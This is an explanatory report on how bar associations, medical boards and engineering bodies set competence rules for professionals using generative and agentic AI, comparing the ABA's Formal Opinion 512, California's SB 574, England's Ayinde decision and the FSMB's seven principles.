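# Competence Rules for Generative AI in Law, Medicine and Engineering

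## Who sets competence rules, and what competence means

Lawyers, doctors and licensed engineers have a duty of competence, which requires them to have the knowledge and skill their work demands and to understand the tools they use. The duty is older than generative AI, the software that writes text, images or computer code on request. Since 2023, bar associations, medical boards and engineering bodies have issued many documents on using this software competently. Professionals can lose their licence to practise for breaching some of these documents, while others are not binding. To tell them apart, readers need to know who issues each kind of document and what the duty required before generative AI.

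The usual argument for a duty of competence starts with the client, who hires a professional to do work the client cannot do and therefore has trouble judging. A patient who gets better cannot easily tell whether the treatment helped, and a client who loses in court may never learn whether the cause was a weak case or a weak lawyer. Bad work also harms people who never chose the professional, such as drivers on a bridge, or an opponent who has to pay a lawyer to answer a baseless claim. Regulators cite this public harm to justify regulation. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), in its *Overview of State Medical Boards*, gives the potential harm from incompetent or impaired doctors as the reason for regulating medicine. North Carolina's engineering rules are meant to "safeguard the life, health, property and welfare of the public", as Eben quotes them in *Rules regulating how Professional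 Engineers exercise “Responsible charge” have changed*.

The American Bar Association (ABA), a national membership body, traces its ethics codes back to 1908 on its page for the *Model Rules of Professional Conduct*. But competence became an explicit ethical requirement for lawyers only after 1970, according to *Competence*, a chapter of the annotated edition of those rules. The code that states began adopting then required competence without defining it.

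### Who can take away a licence

The first thing to find out about any body in this field is whether it can stop someone from practising. A licensing body has the legal power to grant, restrict or remove the right to practise. A professional society may publish an ethics code and expel members who break it, but it cannot take away their licences, so they can still practise.

In the United States, courts set the conduct rules for lawyers, usually through the highest court of each state. Washington is typical. Its supreme court adopts the rules and has the final say on what they mean. Every lawyer in the state must join the Washington State Bar Association, which runs the disciplinary office on the court's behalf, but the bar's *Advisory Opinions* describes its own committee's opinions as advisory only. The ABA drafts the Model Rules and issues formal opinions on how to read them. Most states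 have used the Model Rules as their starting point, but a state can adopt, change or ignore them. In August 2026, a New York City Bar committee that wanted a national framework for AI asked for a place in the Model Rules, as Law360 reported in *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*.

Changing a binding rule can take months. The Colorado Bar Association, in *The 2026 AI-Related Amendments to the Colorado Rules of Professional Conduct*, describes how one set of changes went from a subcommittee to a standing committee over several months, then through public comment and a hearing, before the state supreme court approved it without alteration. The Colorado Supreme Court's *Rule Change 2026(02)* (2026) took effect on 8 January 2026, the day the court adopted it.

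Every state has a Medical Practice Act, a statute that sets the requirements for practising medicine and gives a medical board the authority to enforce them, according to the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB). A board that receives a complaint can investigate, hold hearings and suspend or revoke a licence. Milder outcomes include reprimands, fines, probation and extra training, according to the FSMB's *About Physician Discipline*. The federation has none of these powers. "We don't license or discipline — our member boards do", wrote Sherman in *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (2026), a set of slides giving the personal views of an FSMB speaker. The federation supports its 69 member boards with services and model policies. The American Medical Association, the best-known doctors' society, publishes a code of ethics but has no licensing power.

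Engineering follows the medical pattern. State boards license engineers, and the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) brings the boards together. Its stated mission is to "advance licensure" (*Action Items and Conference Reports*, 2026). The council's *Model Law* (2023) is a template, which CSI (2024), a construction-industry body, describes as suggested language for state laws and regulations. Societies such as the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) and the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) publish codes of ethics for their members. Boards can tailor penalties to competence problems. In North Carolina, the board can restrict an engineer's area of practice, impose more education or require a new examination, according to NCDOT's *Ethics Program 2026*, a training course for state transport engineers. However, many states let engineers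 who work for manufacturers practise without a licence, so a board's rule on AI may never apply to the designer of a car part.

All of this counts as self-regulation, meaning that members of the profession do most of the rule-making and discipline under powers granted by the state. Their share of the work varies by country. In England and Wales, the Legal Services Act 2007 separated representing lawyers from regulating them. The Law Society represents solicitors, the Solicitors Regulation Authority writes and enforces their conduct rules, and a separate tribunal can strike them off. Ontario did not separate these functions. A statute gives the Law Society of Ontario power to license lawyers, write their rules and discipline them, and the licensees elect most of its governing board. Unlike the Law Society in England and Wales, it is a licensing body, so the institution that issues its guidance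 on AI would also bring any disciplinary case.

### Which documents bind

Six kinds of document carry most of what professional bodies have written about competence. The table ranks them from strongest to weakest.

| Instrument | Usual source | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Legislature | Has the force of law and gives licensing bodies their powers |
| Binding rule | State supreme court, or a board acting under a statute | A breach is grounds for discipline |
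| Official comment to a rule | Usually the court that adopts the rule | Guides the reading of the rule and normally adds no duty |
| Formal opinion | Ethics committee of a bar or society | Advisory, though a court may find it persuasive |
| Guideline | Court, board or society | Recommends a way to comply |
| Position statement | Board or society | Announces the issuer's view |

The most important distinction is between the text of a rule and its comments (the second and third rows). Under the ABA's explanation, which Nebraska adopted in the Nebraska Judicial Branch's *Scope*, the text of each rule is authoritative, and the comments interpret it without adding obligations. Actual comments are less clear-cut. Raymond argues in *No Comment* that people broadly misunderstand their role, and points to their mix of mandatory and advisory language. The Minnesota Office of Lawyers Professional Responsibility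 has explained that its state never adopted the comments and printed them for convenience. But the office recommends that lawyers follow them, because they generally reflect how it reads and enforces the rules.

Connecticut's conduct rules have the force of law, but opinions from the bar's ethics committee do not bind the courts or the grievance committee, according to the Connecticut Bar Association's *Informal Ethics Opinions* page. Still, the state's supreme court has occasionally called those opinions well reasoned.

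A document is also not binding simply because a high-ranking body issued it. *In re Amendments to Article V, Rule 1.1* (2026), a Rhode Island Supreme Court order of 17 June 2026, amended the official comment on competence and adopted guidelines on generative AI that by their own terms do not "carry the force of law". The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its House of Delegates approved in October, runs to 96 pages. But the association has no power over licences, so a New York lawyer cannot face discipline for breaching the guidelines alone.

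A medical board's position statement probably deserves more of a doctor's attention than a formal opinion from a distant society, despite its place at the bottom of the table, because the board decides its own disciplinary cases. This probably holds even for the DC Board of Medicine, which treats its guidelines and position statements as non-mandatory until it turns them into regulations. In North Carolina, position statements explain the meaning of existing laws and rules, according to *State Member Board Briefs* (2024). A board lawyer called them safe harbours in *Position statements*, a North Carolina Medical Board podcast episode, meaning that a doctor who follows the board's guidance on a subject will not face discipline over it. But the board warns doctors in its *Position Statement Compendium* (2026) not to read its silence on a subject as the absence of an enforceable standard. The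 position statement that NCEES (2025) adopted on AI carries less weight because the council disciplines no one.

Besides discipline, the main risk a professional faces is a negligence suit, in which an injured client or patient seeks money. Under the Nebraska scope note, breaching a conduct rule does not by itself give anyone a right to sue, though it may be evidence that the lawyer fell below the proper standard. Conversely, a single error may be malpractice without being an ethics violation, as the insurer Lawyers Mutual tells its lawyers in *Competence is the Cornerstone for Success*.

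### The duty before AI

ABA Model Rule 1.1 requires a lawyer to provide competent representation, which means the "legal knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation reasonably necessary for the representation". Minnesota's version, the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 1.1 Competence*, includes the ABA comments, which list factors such as the matter's complexity, the lawyer's experience and the chance to consult someone who knows the field. High-stakes matters require more preparation. A beginner can be competent in an unfamiliar area after enough study, so competence under the rule depends more on readiness for a particular matter than on general ability.

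In August 2012, the ABA's House of Delegates voted to amend Comment 8 so that a lawyer's duty to keep up with legal developments included "the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology". The ABA Journal's *Lawyers Have Duty to Stay Current on Technology's Risks and Benefits* reported that lawyers could no longer be Luddites. The wording is vague, and *The Twenty-First Century Lawyer's Evolving Ethical Duty of Competence* (Perlman, 2014) confirmed that this was intentional. Perlman had been chief reporter of the commission that proposed the change, which expected the necessary skills to change with the technology and did not try to list them. His own examples were passwords, encryption, electronic evidence and simple internet searches. One Iowa lawyer had faced discipline after raising money from clients for a Nigerian inheritance scam that a quick search would have exposed.

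LawNext's *40 States, D.C. and P.R. Have Adopted the Duty of Technology Competence* lists 40 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico as having adopted the phrase or something close to it by May 2026. Rhode Island's June order brought the total to at least 41 states. The versions differ in small ways that could matter to a lawyer accused of incompetence. North Dakota Courts' *Rule 1.1 Competence* has "must" where the ABA wrote "should", and the state bar association adopted New York's comment. LawNext reported that New Jersey's supreme court rejected the phrase in 2025 without giving reasons and chose a small training requirement instead.

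The obligation to check a program's output comes more naturally from the word "thoroughness" in the rule itself than from Comment 8. The comment's phrase "keep abreast" describes a state of knowledge, and a lawyer can know that a program invents cases and still cite one in a filing when busy. The requirement of thoroughness already covered a junior associate's memo long before lawyers used such software.

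Doctors have no equivalent one-sentence definition of competence. Their central test is the standard of care, the level of skill expected of a reasonable practitioner in the same circumstances. It comes from negligence law, and the parties to a lawsuit usually prove it through expert testimony about what a competent doctor in that specialty would have done. The patient must also show that the doctor's failure to meet this standard caused an injury. Medical boards apply their own versions when they judge complaints, using their state practice act's definition of incompetence. Lawyers face a comparable test in malpractice suits, and the District of Columbia also includes one in its ethics rules. The D.C. Bar's *Rule 1.1* requires a lawyer to show the skill and care that other lawyers generally give in similar matters.

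A test based on what colleagues do can adapt to new tools without anyone rewriting it, but a careless habit may start to look reasonable once enough people share it. Courts can refuse to accept a common practice as reasonable. In 1932 a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, even though most of the trade went without them. However, American courts have traditionally deferred more to custom in medicine than in other fields, so how doctors use a new tool strongly influences the legal standard they will later have to meet.

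Engineers must work only in areas where they are qualified, but their most distinctive duty is to control the work they seal. A licensed engineer may seal plans only after being in responsible charge of the work, which the NCEES model law defines as direct control and personal supervision. In *Responsible Charge*, NSPE interpreted this to mean that the engineer must be actively engaged from conception to completion and must make the engineering decisions or direct the people who make them. Under that interpretation, only reviewing finished drawings is not enough, even if every number in them is right.

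States write the idea into law differently. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2024) told licensees that, under an amended rule, engineers may not seal work done outside that control and supervision and must have full professional knowledge of the work they seal. The Oregon Administrative Rules' *Responsible Charge* divides the idea into tasks, including choosing the method, setting quality controls, reviewing calculations and correcting errors. The California Business and Professions Code's *Section 6703* bases its definition on independent judgment and expressly excludes financial liability, whereas the Alabama Administrative Code includes legal responsibility for the work in its definition.

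### What the software does

Older legal and medical software mostly retrieved, sorted or flagged information, whereas generative AI composes new text. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from a very large amount of text which words tend to follow others. It then writes its answer a fragment at a time, picking a likely continuation each time. The result is very often correct, because correct statements are common in the text it learned from and because developers train it further to be accurate. But a likely continuation may still be false. For example, court citations follow a rigid format of two names, a volume number, an abbreviation and a page number, and a model trained on thousands of them can write a perfectly formatted citation to a case that never happened.

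This is usually called hallucination, meaning false content that the system presents as fact. Invented cases are the best-known example, but the Rhode Island court's description also covers real cases that do not fit the point and misleading accounts of what an authority holds. These are harder to spot because a search for the case will find it. A model's errors are also as fluent as the rest of its writing, so readers can't treat clumsy prose as a hint of careless thinking, as they often can with human work.

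Developers have reduced the problem by connecting models to search engines and databases and by having them review their own drafts. In his slides, Sherman says that 2026 models catch their own mistakes, but he later warns that a tool "does not know when it is wrong" and will give a non-existent citation with complete confidence. Both can be true of the same product if it corrects many errors but gives no sign of the ones it missed.

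Agentic AI carries out a task of many steps with little human input. It might search a set of records, choose what to do, operate other software and respond to the result. Sherman separates tools that propose, leaving a person to decide, from tools that act "without a human reviewing each step". The underlying model may be the same in both, but a professional can review a chatbot's answer before anyone uses it, while an agent may already have acted by the time the professional can step in. UpDoc, an agent that American regulators cleared in December 2025, adjusts patients' insulin doses and orders laboratory tests between visits. The clinician sets the limits in advance, and may see a particular change of dose only after the patient has received it.

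## What the rules require of lawyers

Most American guidance on lawyers' use of generative AI builds on Formal Opinion 512, which the ABA's ethics committee issued in July 2024. The opinion is advisory and explains how the existing Model Rules on competence, confidentiality, communication, candour, supervision and fees apply to lawyers who use these tools. State bars have since repeated its advice, issued stricter guidance and occasionally disagreed with it. California has gone furthest, with a statute that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

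### The ABA's sliding scale

Under the opinion, a competent lawyer has to know the tool and check its work. The committee asked for a "reasonable understanding" of what the specific tool can and cannot do. Lawyers need not become experts and may rely on someone who is, but they have to keep up as the products change. Knowing only that AI makes mistakes is probably not enough, because the test concerns the tool the lawyer uses. The lawyer should know, for example, whether a chatbot searches a legal database before answering and whether the vendor keeps what users type. In a law review article, Conley (2025) treats the choice of tool as part of competence and says the lawyer must make an informed decision that using this tool for this task is in the client's best interest.

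The committee warned that a lawyer who relies on AI output without an "appropriate degree of independent verification or review" could breach the duty of competence. The right degree depends on the tool and the task. In the committee's example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarize a large set of long contracts does not necessarily have to read them all if the lawyer has already tried the tool on a smaller set, read those contracts in full and found the summaries accurate. A lawyer may also need to check less when using a tool built for legal work or doing a narrow task such as generating ideas, particularly if the lawyer has had good experience with the tool.

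The contract example is sensible, but the committee left out the sample size. If a lawyer checks 50 summaries, a tool that gets 1% of summaries wrong will show no errors about 60% of the time, and a tool that gets 6% wrong will show none about 5% of the time. Across 1,000 similar contracts, those tools would produce about 10 and 60 faulty summaries. The committee left lawyers to judge how many errors are acceptable. Ten may be tolerable in a rough inventory but disastrous if one missed clause could end an acquisition.

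Lawyers have complained that the scale is too vague. Holland & Knight (2025), a law firm, pointed out that the contract example gives little help with legal research and drafting. Vendors such as Westlaw and Lexis now promote AI for that work, which is also where New York lawyers erred in the Avianca case, filing invented precedents in 2023. Katten's *ABA Weighs in on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice* similarly complained that the opinion may raise as many questions as it answers.

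The committee has a good answer to this objection for court filings. In its discussion of candour, it told lawyers to review AI output before submitting it, including the analysis and citations, and to correct misstatements, missing controlling authority and misleading arguments. The required level of review therefore stops varying once a document is going to a judge. A defender could add that nobody could have fixed a procedure in 2024 for products that change every few months. But neither point answers the objection for a research memo or a letter of advice, where a false case can do just as much harm and no judge or opponent will look it up.

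The committee's suggestion that legal AI tools may need less checking is harder to defend. Shortly before the opinion came out, Stanford researchers reported that leading legal research products also gave false answers. The committee hedged with "may" and gave most weight to the lawyer's own experience with the tool. But that experience is a weak safeguard, because a lawyer who rarely checks will rarely find an error and will remember the tool as reliable.

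Fee rules determine who pays for checking AI output. Under Opinion 512, a lawyer who bills by the hour can charge for reviewing an AI draft but generally not for learning to use the tool. Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI* reported that, under the New York guidelines, lawyers likewise should not bill for learning a new tool or for the time AI saved them. The ABA committee also thought it might be unreasonable to charge the same flat fee for work that AI has made much faster. Virginia's bar disagreed in its Legal Ethics Opinion 1901 because time is only one factor in whether a fee is reasonable.

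### What other states added

The Texas standard is close to the ABA's. Opinion 705, issued by the state's Professional Ethics Committee in February 2025, asks for a "reasonable and current understanding" of the technology, because a lawyer without that understanding cannot weigh the risks of hallucination, incomplete data, or exposing a client's secrets. The word "current" adds to the standard itself a point the ABA had made in a separate warning. The duty applies only to lawyers who choose to use generative AI.

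Lawyers may not always be free to decline to use AI. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026), Formal Opinion 2026-01, predicts that AI will "evolve into an actual standard of basic competence" as more law schools teach it. The ABA committee had also foreseen that tools could become ubiquitous and change what competence means. Neither body currently requires lawyers to use AI. But if a tool reliably found precedents that human researchers missed, refusing to use it would start to look like refusing to use a legal database.

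Alabama's opinion covers agentic as well as generative AI, and applies to solo practitioners and large firms alike. It states that AI "does not create new ethical duties for lawyers" and only applies existing ones in a new setting. It also calls for lawyers to be open with clients about AI use, partly to prevent inflated bills, according to Law360's *Ala. State Bar Sets Guidance For Atty AI Use, Billing*.

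New York has gone into far more detail. The guidelines that the New York State Bar Association approved on 31 October 2026 cover competence in Guideline 1A, "Competence Use of AI Tools", and checking in Guideline 3A, "Diligence and Verification of AI-Assisted Work". The guidelines are short, but the commentary on competence alone runs to nearly twenty pages. One of the association's stated aims is to ensure "that legal decisions are in human hands" (quoted in Katz, 2026, *Guidelines on artificial intelligence issued for lawyers*).

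New York's Guideline 3A improves slightly on the ABA's scheme by placing checking under diligence, the duty to do the work with proper care. The ABA committee treated checking as part of competence, so a lawyer who failed to check could argue that they understood the tool. That defence doesn't help against a charge of poor diligence. The New York association also wrote a separate guideline for "Agentic AI and Systems Authorized to Act" and put it with the duties of supervision.

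The guidelines are not binding, but New York's courts have a binding rule, Part 161. It has been in force since 1 June 2026 and lets lawyers use AI to prepare court papers without having to disclose it (New York State Bar Association, 2026). The lawyer must "carefully review the paper and independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. This is stricter than a sliding scale, because the lawyer has to ensure a result. It is also narrower, because a real case that the lawyer has misdescribed is not obviously "fabricated", although older rules against false statements and frivolous arguments may cover it.

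Coverage elsewhere is uneven. Justia's *AI and Attorney Ethics Rules*, a survey of the 50 states, found no official guidance in Alaska, while in Arizona it found that a committee set up by the state supreme court had published best practices requiring lawyers to check their work product and not defer to the AI's judgment. Some bodies have gone on to issue guidance on single tasks. The New York City Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 2026-2* (2026) deals only with using AI to record, transcribe and summarise conversations with people who are not clients.

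### California's draft comments and guidance

California lawyers face three sets of texts, which differ in legal force and are not fully consistent. The State Bar, which licenses the state's lawyers, has published guidance. Its ethics committee has drafted changes to the conduct rules at the request of the state supreme court. The legislature has passed Senate Bill 574 (SB 574).

The Practical Guidance, which dates from 2023, is the oldest and weakest of them. In May 2026, *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* (Mohebbi and Brewer, 2026) asked the State Bar's trustees to approve a replacement, and the trustees approved it. The new version is meant to address the "unique challenges presented by the use of agentic artificial intelligence" (quoted in Daily Journal, 2026). Wilson Elser's *California State Bar Issues 2026 Ethics Guidance on AI Use* (2026) sums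 up its familiar core as a rule that AI may assist lawyers but may not displace their duties, including competence, diligence and supervision.

The first draft of the rule changes was much stricter. Under a new comment to the competence rule, lawyers would have had to independently review and verify any AI output they used in representing a client. California Courts Newsroom's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026) noted that the changes would add specific AI obligations to the state's rules for the first time. Read literally, the comment would have ruled out the ABA's sampling method in California, since a lawyer with 1,000 AI summaries would have had to verify all 1,000 before using them.

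The committee softened its proposal after public comments. The June version, set out in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asks lawyers to exercise professional judgment over every aspect of their use of technology, including the inputs and outputs. It keeps a firm duty to verify only for legal authorities. Lawyers who cite a case to a client or an opponent must verify that it exists and that the citation is accurate. Under a comment to the candour rule, no authority cited to a court may be "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context". The revised draft therefore fills the gap that Opinion 512 left for letters of advice, at least for citations. It gives much less help with other errors, such as a wrong summary of a witness statement, where lawyers must still rely on their judgment.

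Under other draft comments, managing lawyers would have to make reasonable efforts to set internal policies on AI, and lawyers would have to instruct their nonlawyer staff on using it ethically. Whether to tell a client about AI would depend on factors such as how new and risky the technology is and how sophisticated the client is. "Revealing" a client's confidences would include exposing them to an AI system when that creates a substantial risk of misuse.

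The Daily Journal pointed out that all of these changes amend comments, not the text of any rule. This matters more in California than in most states because, under California's rules, comments are not a basis for imposing discipline. A State Bar prosecutor would have to prove a breach of the underlying rule and could use the comment only to explain that rule.

### SB 574

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 574 on 30 September 2026. It adds a section on generative AI to the law that governs the state's lawyers, and amends the procedural law on signing court papers. GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) reproduces the final text.

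Under the broadest provision of California's SB 574, an attorney "shall not delegate the practice of law to generative artificial intelligence". The legislature did not define delegation. California courts have long treated drafting contracts and giving legal advice as practising law, so on a literal reading a lawyer could not ask a chatbot for a first draft of a lease. But the next sentence regulates attorneys who use AI "to assist in the practice of law", which would make no sense if all such use were illegal. Lawyers at Holland & Knight, quoted in Carolino's *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use* (2026), read the ban as allowing research, drafting and document review as long as the attorney remains responsible for the legal judgment behind them. The law firm Farella Braun + Martel predicted in *SB 574 Advances* (2026) that the ban would do little to deter lawyers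 from using AI as a tool.

The wording for arbitrators supports this mild reading. Arbitrators may not delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to AI, but the legislature chose looser wording for attorneys.

Attorneys must take reasonable steps to verify the accuracy of AI output and to correct errors in any material they use. This is close to the ABA's position, since what is reasonable can vary with the task. The duty is much stricter for citations in court papers. A filing may not contain any citation that an attorney responsible for submitting it "has not personally verified". Reasonable effort is not enough, and the duty applies wherever the citation came from. Holland & Knight noted that this includes citations from an associate, a paralegal or an old brief. Partners who have always relied on junior lawyers to check citations will have to change their habits, even if they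 never use AI.

Earlier versions of the bill covered citations that the attorney had not "personally read and verified", according to the version history in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026), but the legislature removed "read and" before passing it. An attorney could now argue that confirming a case in a database is enough. Carolino reports Holland & Knight's view that reasonable verification may mean confirming that the authority exists, remains good law and supports the point. A lawyer can do the first two with software, but the third is hard to do without reading at least part of the case. The deletion will therefore make little difference if courts adopt that view, but if they accept a database search, the law will cover invented cases and not real ones cited for things they never held.

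The amended procedural section has two further limits. It does not apply to discovery motions, which concern disputes over exchanging evidence and take up much of a litigator's time, so the strict citation rule seems not to cover them. An opponent also cannot file a motion for sanctions under the section until the lawyer has had 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper. The general duty to take reasonable steps has neither limit.

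The statute also requires attorneys who use generative AI to disclose it to the court "for all documents submitted to the court". The legislature's digest of the bill and Carolino's list of what attorneys must do both omit this duty. The duty has no threshold, so it seems to cover an attorney who has a chatbot tidy the grammar of a brief. The legislature did not specify what a disclosure should contain. Attorneys need only consider disclosing their use of generative AI for content provided to the public. A firm with offices in Los Angeles and Manhattan will have to disclose in one state's courts but not in the other's.

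Under California's text, attorneys may not put nonpublic information into an AI system unless access to it is restricted to the attorney and to authorised people who are bound to protect it. An early draft banned only "public" systems, but the final version depends on who can see the data. Protected details include dates of birth, medical and financial information, and the addresses of witnesses. Under Opinion 512, a lawyer can put client information into a tool that learns from its inputs if the client gives informed consent, which requires more than a standard clause in the engagement letter. California's text has no exception for consent.

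A California State Assembly committee listed the duties that already applied to lawyers, including competence, diligence and the duty never to mislead a judge. Requiring lawyers to verify AI output adds little to those duties. The requirements to disclose AI use and to personally verify every citation go further, and a lawyer could break either one even if the brief contained no mistakes.

### England and Wales after Ayinde

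In England and Wales, the clearest statement of the duty comes from the Divisional Court's June 2025 decision in *Ayinde v Haringey*, which dealt with two cases together. In one, a barrister had cited five non-existent authorities in a housing claim against a London council. In the other, a solicitor had filed material with 18 non-existent authorities after relying on his client's research.

The court held that lawyers who use AI for legal research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before using them in their work, whether in advice to clients or in court documents. The sources it named are the official databases of legislation and judgments, the official law reports, and the databases of reputable legal publishers. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, which the court compared to relying on a trainee's work.

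The judgment drew on existing conduct rules for solicitors and barristers. Solicitors must give competent service, must not mislead the court and remain accountable for the work of people they supervise. Barristers owe a duty to the court and must use their own professional judgment. A solicitor therefore cannot pass the blame to a client or junior who did the research, and a barrister cannot pass it to the solicitor.

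For legal research, this is a better rule than the ABA's. It has no sliding scale, and it specifies where a lawyer must look, which rules out the common shortcut of asking the chatbot whether its cases are real. It also closes the gap for letters of advice. But its scope is narrow, because the judges were dealing with false citations and had no reason to decide how carefully a solicitor should check an AI summary of 1,000 contracts. The ABA's rule is still more useful on that question because it gives an answer, though an imprecise one.

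The court also doubted that guidance alone would work. It called on heads of chambers, managing partners and regulators to take practical and effective measures, and warned that in future cases it would ask whether they had done so. California's draft comment on managing lawyers has a similar aim but is not backed by such a warning from a court.

### AI agents and the old rules

Nearly all of these texts are written for a lawyer who receives AI output, checks it and then uses it. AI agents can act before that check, which is the best argument that current AI use no longer fits the existing rules.

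The nearest existing rule is the one on supervising nonlawyers. In 2012 the ABA changed "assistants" to "assistance" in its title to cover outside services, but the text still requires the lawyer to make reasonable efforts to ensure that a "person's conduct" is compatible with the lawyer's duties. Much of what makes supervision work with people is missing with software. A paralegal who is unsure can ask, and one who has made a serious mistake usually remembers it. A supervisor also learns over time which tasks a particular paralegal finds hard, but an AI agent may handle a difficult task well and then fail at an easy one.

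Alabama's position is that AI creates no new duties. The duties belong to the lawyer, whatever kind of assistant does the work. A lawyer who lets an AI agent send unchecked emails to clients has failed to supervise, just as if a temp had sent them. General rules like these also do not go out of date with each new product. They work well for deciding who is to blame afterwards, but are less helpful to a lawyer who wants to know beforehand which tasks an agent may do alone.

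Robert (2026), in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*, reported on 3 December that a proposed advisory opinion would tell lawyers never to let AI agents take depositions, negotiate claims or do anything else that calls for an attorney's own judgment. The bar has not yet approved it. Opinion 512 had already told lawyers not to leave negotiation or legal advice to AI tools alone. Florida's main change would be to rule out using agents for such work even under a lawyer's supervision. This rule would be clearer, but it would also forbid an agent from negotiating a small claim within limits set by the lawyer, even if the client wanted to save money that way.

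An example in the Florida draft shows the limits of a list of forbidden tasks. An agent that manages a lawyer's calendar could, with broad access, assign other agents to read the lawyer's emails, record and transcribe meetings, notify the people attending and draft agendas. Little of this calls for legal judgment, so a ban on delegating judgment would not prevent it. Yet the agent could record a client without warning, or send the other side an agenda that reveals the client's strategy. The draft recommends that lawyers tell clients when an agent is recording them. For other risks, it relies on the lawyer understanding the risks of each task, much as the ABA calls for a "reasonable understanding" of the specific tool. For an agent, that understanding has to include which accounts it can open and what it can send without the lawyer's approval.

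The New York City Bar committee called for a national framework on the premise, according to Law360, that AI tools "may assist legal work but cannot substitute for professional legal judgment". Alabama, California and Florida have each drawn a different rule from that premise.

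## What the rules require of doctors

The closest medical equivalent of Formal Opinion 512 is FSMB's *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024). Delegates from the state medical boards adopted this policy in April 2024, but it is not binding by itself. In *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors*, Payne (2024) quotes a health lawyer who explained that each state can adopt all of it, adopt part of it or change it freely. North Carolina's board copied one passage almost word for word, and New Mexico's board wrote its own policy. Texas and California have passed laws that bind doctors regardless of what their medical boards decide.

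The federation's ethics committee reasoned that boards license doctors and have no power over software. A doctor's duties therefore stay the same with AI, and only the way of meeting them changes. The committee also expected rules about particular AI products to go out of date faster than boards could write them, so it offered seven general principles.

### The seven principles

| Principle | Doctors should | Others should |
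|---|---|---|
| Transparency and disclosure | Be open with patients about using AI | Boards: write clear disclosure guidelines without needless paperwork |
| Education and understanding | Keep learning what AI can do and where it fails | The federation and medical educators: find teaching material for doctors, boards and patients |
| Responsible use and accountability | Answer for how they use a tool | Hospitals and insurers: train doctors on the tools they choose, share performance reports and review the tools regularly. Developers: build tools that boards can audit |
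| Equity and access | Look for bias and correct it | Everyone: give all patients fair access to the benefits |
| Privacy and data security | Know how a tool uses patient data and be ready to explain it | Developers: protect the data |
| Oversight and regulation | Expect discipline for inappropriate use | Boards: check whether the legal definition of practising medicine covers AI |
| Continual review | Keep up with changes | Boards and lawmakers: keep updating the rules |

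Medical boards can discipline doctors who ignore their share of these duties, but generally not hospitals or software companies, which don't hold medical licences.

The FSMB said the doctor is "ultimately responsible" for a decision made with AI, and that boards should hold the doctor accountable for any harm. How closely a board looks depends on what the tool does. Software that books appointments needs little scrutiny, whereas software that recommends treatment comes close to practising medicine and needs a lot. The ABA's sliding scale helps lawyers decide how much to check beforehand, but the FSMB's mostly helps boards decide how closely to look afterwards, so it is less useful to a doctor treating a patient.

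The federation also expects doctors to know about a tool's design, training data and outputs, so that they can judge its reliability and spot bias. This is more than the "reasonable understanding" the ABA wants from lawyers, and many doctors could not meet this standard because developers tend not to share the information. When Washington's medical commission proposed a policy on AI, WSMA (2024), the state medical association, objected that the draft made physicians responsible for understanding algorithms that might be proprietary.

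The federation asks less of doctors who use "black box" systems, whose workings are too complex for people to follow. The doctor should offer a reasonable interpretation of how the tool reached its recommendation, without having to explain each step, and say why following or ignoring it meets the standard of care. Asking for a medical justification is sensible, since a doctor can defend a prescription on medical grounds without knowing anything about the software. Asking how the tool reached its recommendation invites guesswork. A doctor could ask a chatbot to explain its answer, but the explanation would be more generated text and might not describe how the chatbot reached that answer.

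### Following the advice and rejecting it

Under the policy, a doctor who follows an AI recommendation should be prepared to give a reason. Following it without one may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well. A doctor who rejects the recommendation should write the reason in the record and be ready to defend it if the patient comes to harm. That reason should generally be that following the AI would not have met the standard of care.

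That last condition is mistaken, or at least badly worded. Suppose a tool recommends one blood pressure drug, but the doctor prescribes an equally accepted alternative that suits the patient better because they have taken it before without trouble. The AI's choice would also have met the standard of care, so the doctor's reason is good but doesn't satisfy the condition. The word "generally" allows some exceptions, but the wording still treats the software's answer as the default.

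The paperwork also gives a tired doctor some incentive to go along with the tool. A doctor who disagrees with it must write down a reason, while one who agrees only has to have a reason ready. The FSMB narrowed this gap by adding that the record must show how the doctor used the tool's output in either case. But typing "used the tool's suggestion" takes a few seconds, and writing a clinical argument against the suggestion takes longer.

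Doctors still have a decent reason to record disagreements. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard health law professor, told Payne how bad it would look to a jury if a doctor had ignored repeated alerts that could have saved the patient. A note written at the time is the doctor's best protection in such a trial.

The federation told doctors to get a patient's consent before using an AI tool in their care, because the tool may take in the patient's data. Doctors should also disclose when and how they use AI, and be able to explain the diagnosis and treatment options without its help. Reading out an AI-generated list of risks does not count as informed consent. The policy does not address software that a hospital runs in the background on every admitted patient, where asking each person first may be impractical.

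### What state boards did with it

Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of medical boards with binding AI rules. The closest figure comes from Sherman, who reported in August 2026 that 24 of 63 medical and osteopathic boards had put AI on a meeting agenda since 2023. Most had not moved beyond awareness. *Mapping AI regulation in health care*, a broader analysis of 240 health-AI policies up to January 2026, similarly found mostly advisory documents and few binding clinical rules.

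The New Mexico Medical Board went further than most boards in its *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Medical Practice* (2024, revised August 2025), which covers diagnosis, workflow and communication with patients. Patients "must be informed" when a practitioner uses AI in their care, and the practitioner must explain the AI's role, its limitations and who makes the final decision. The policy has no general requirement to ask for consent. The board also expects less technical knowledge than the federation does. Licensees "should demonstrate a basic understanding" of AI and be aware of its limitations and biases.

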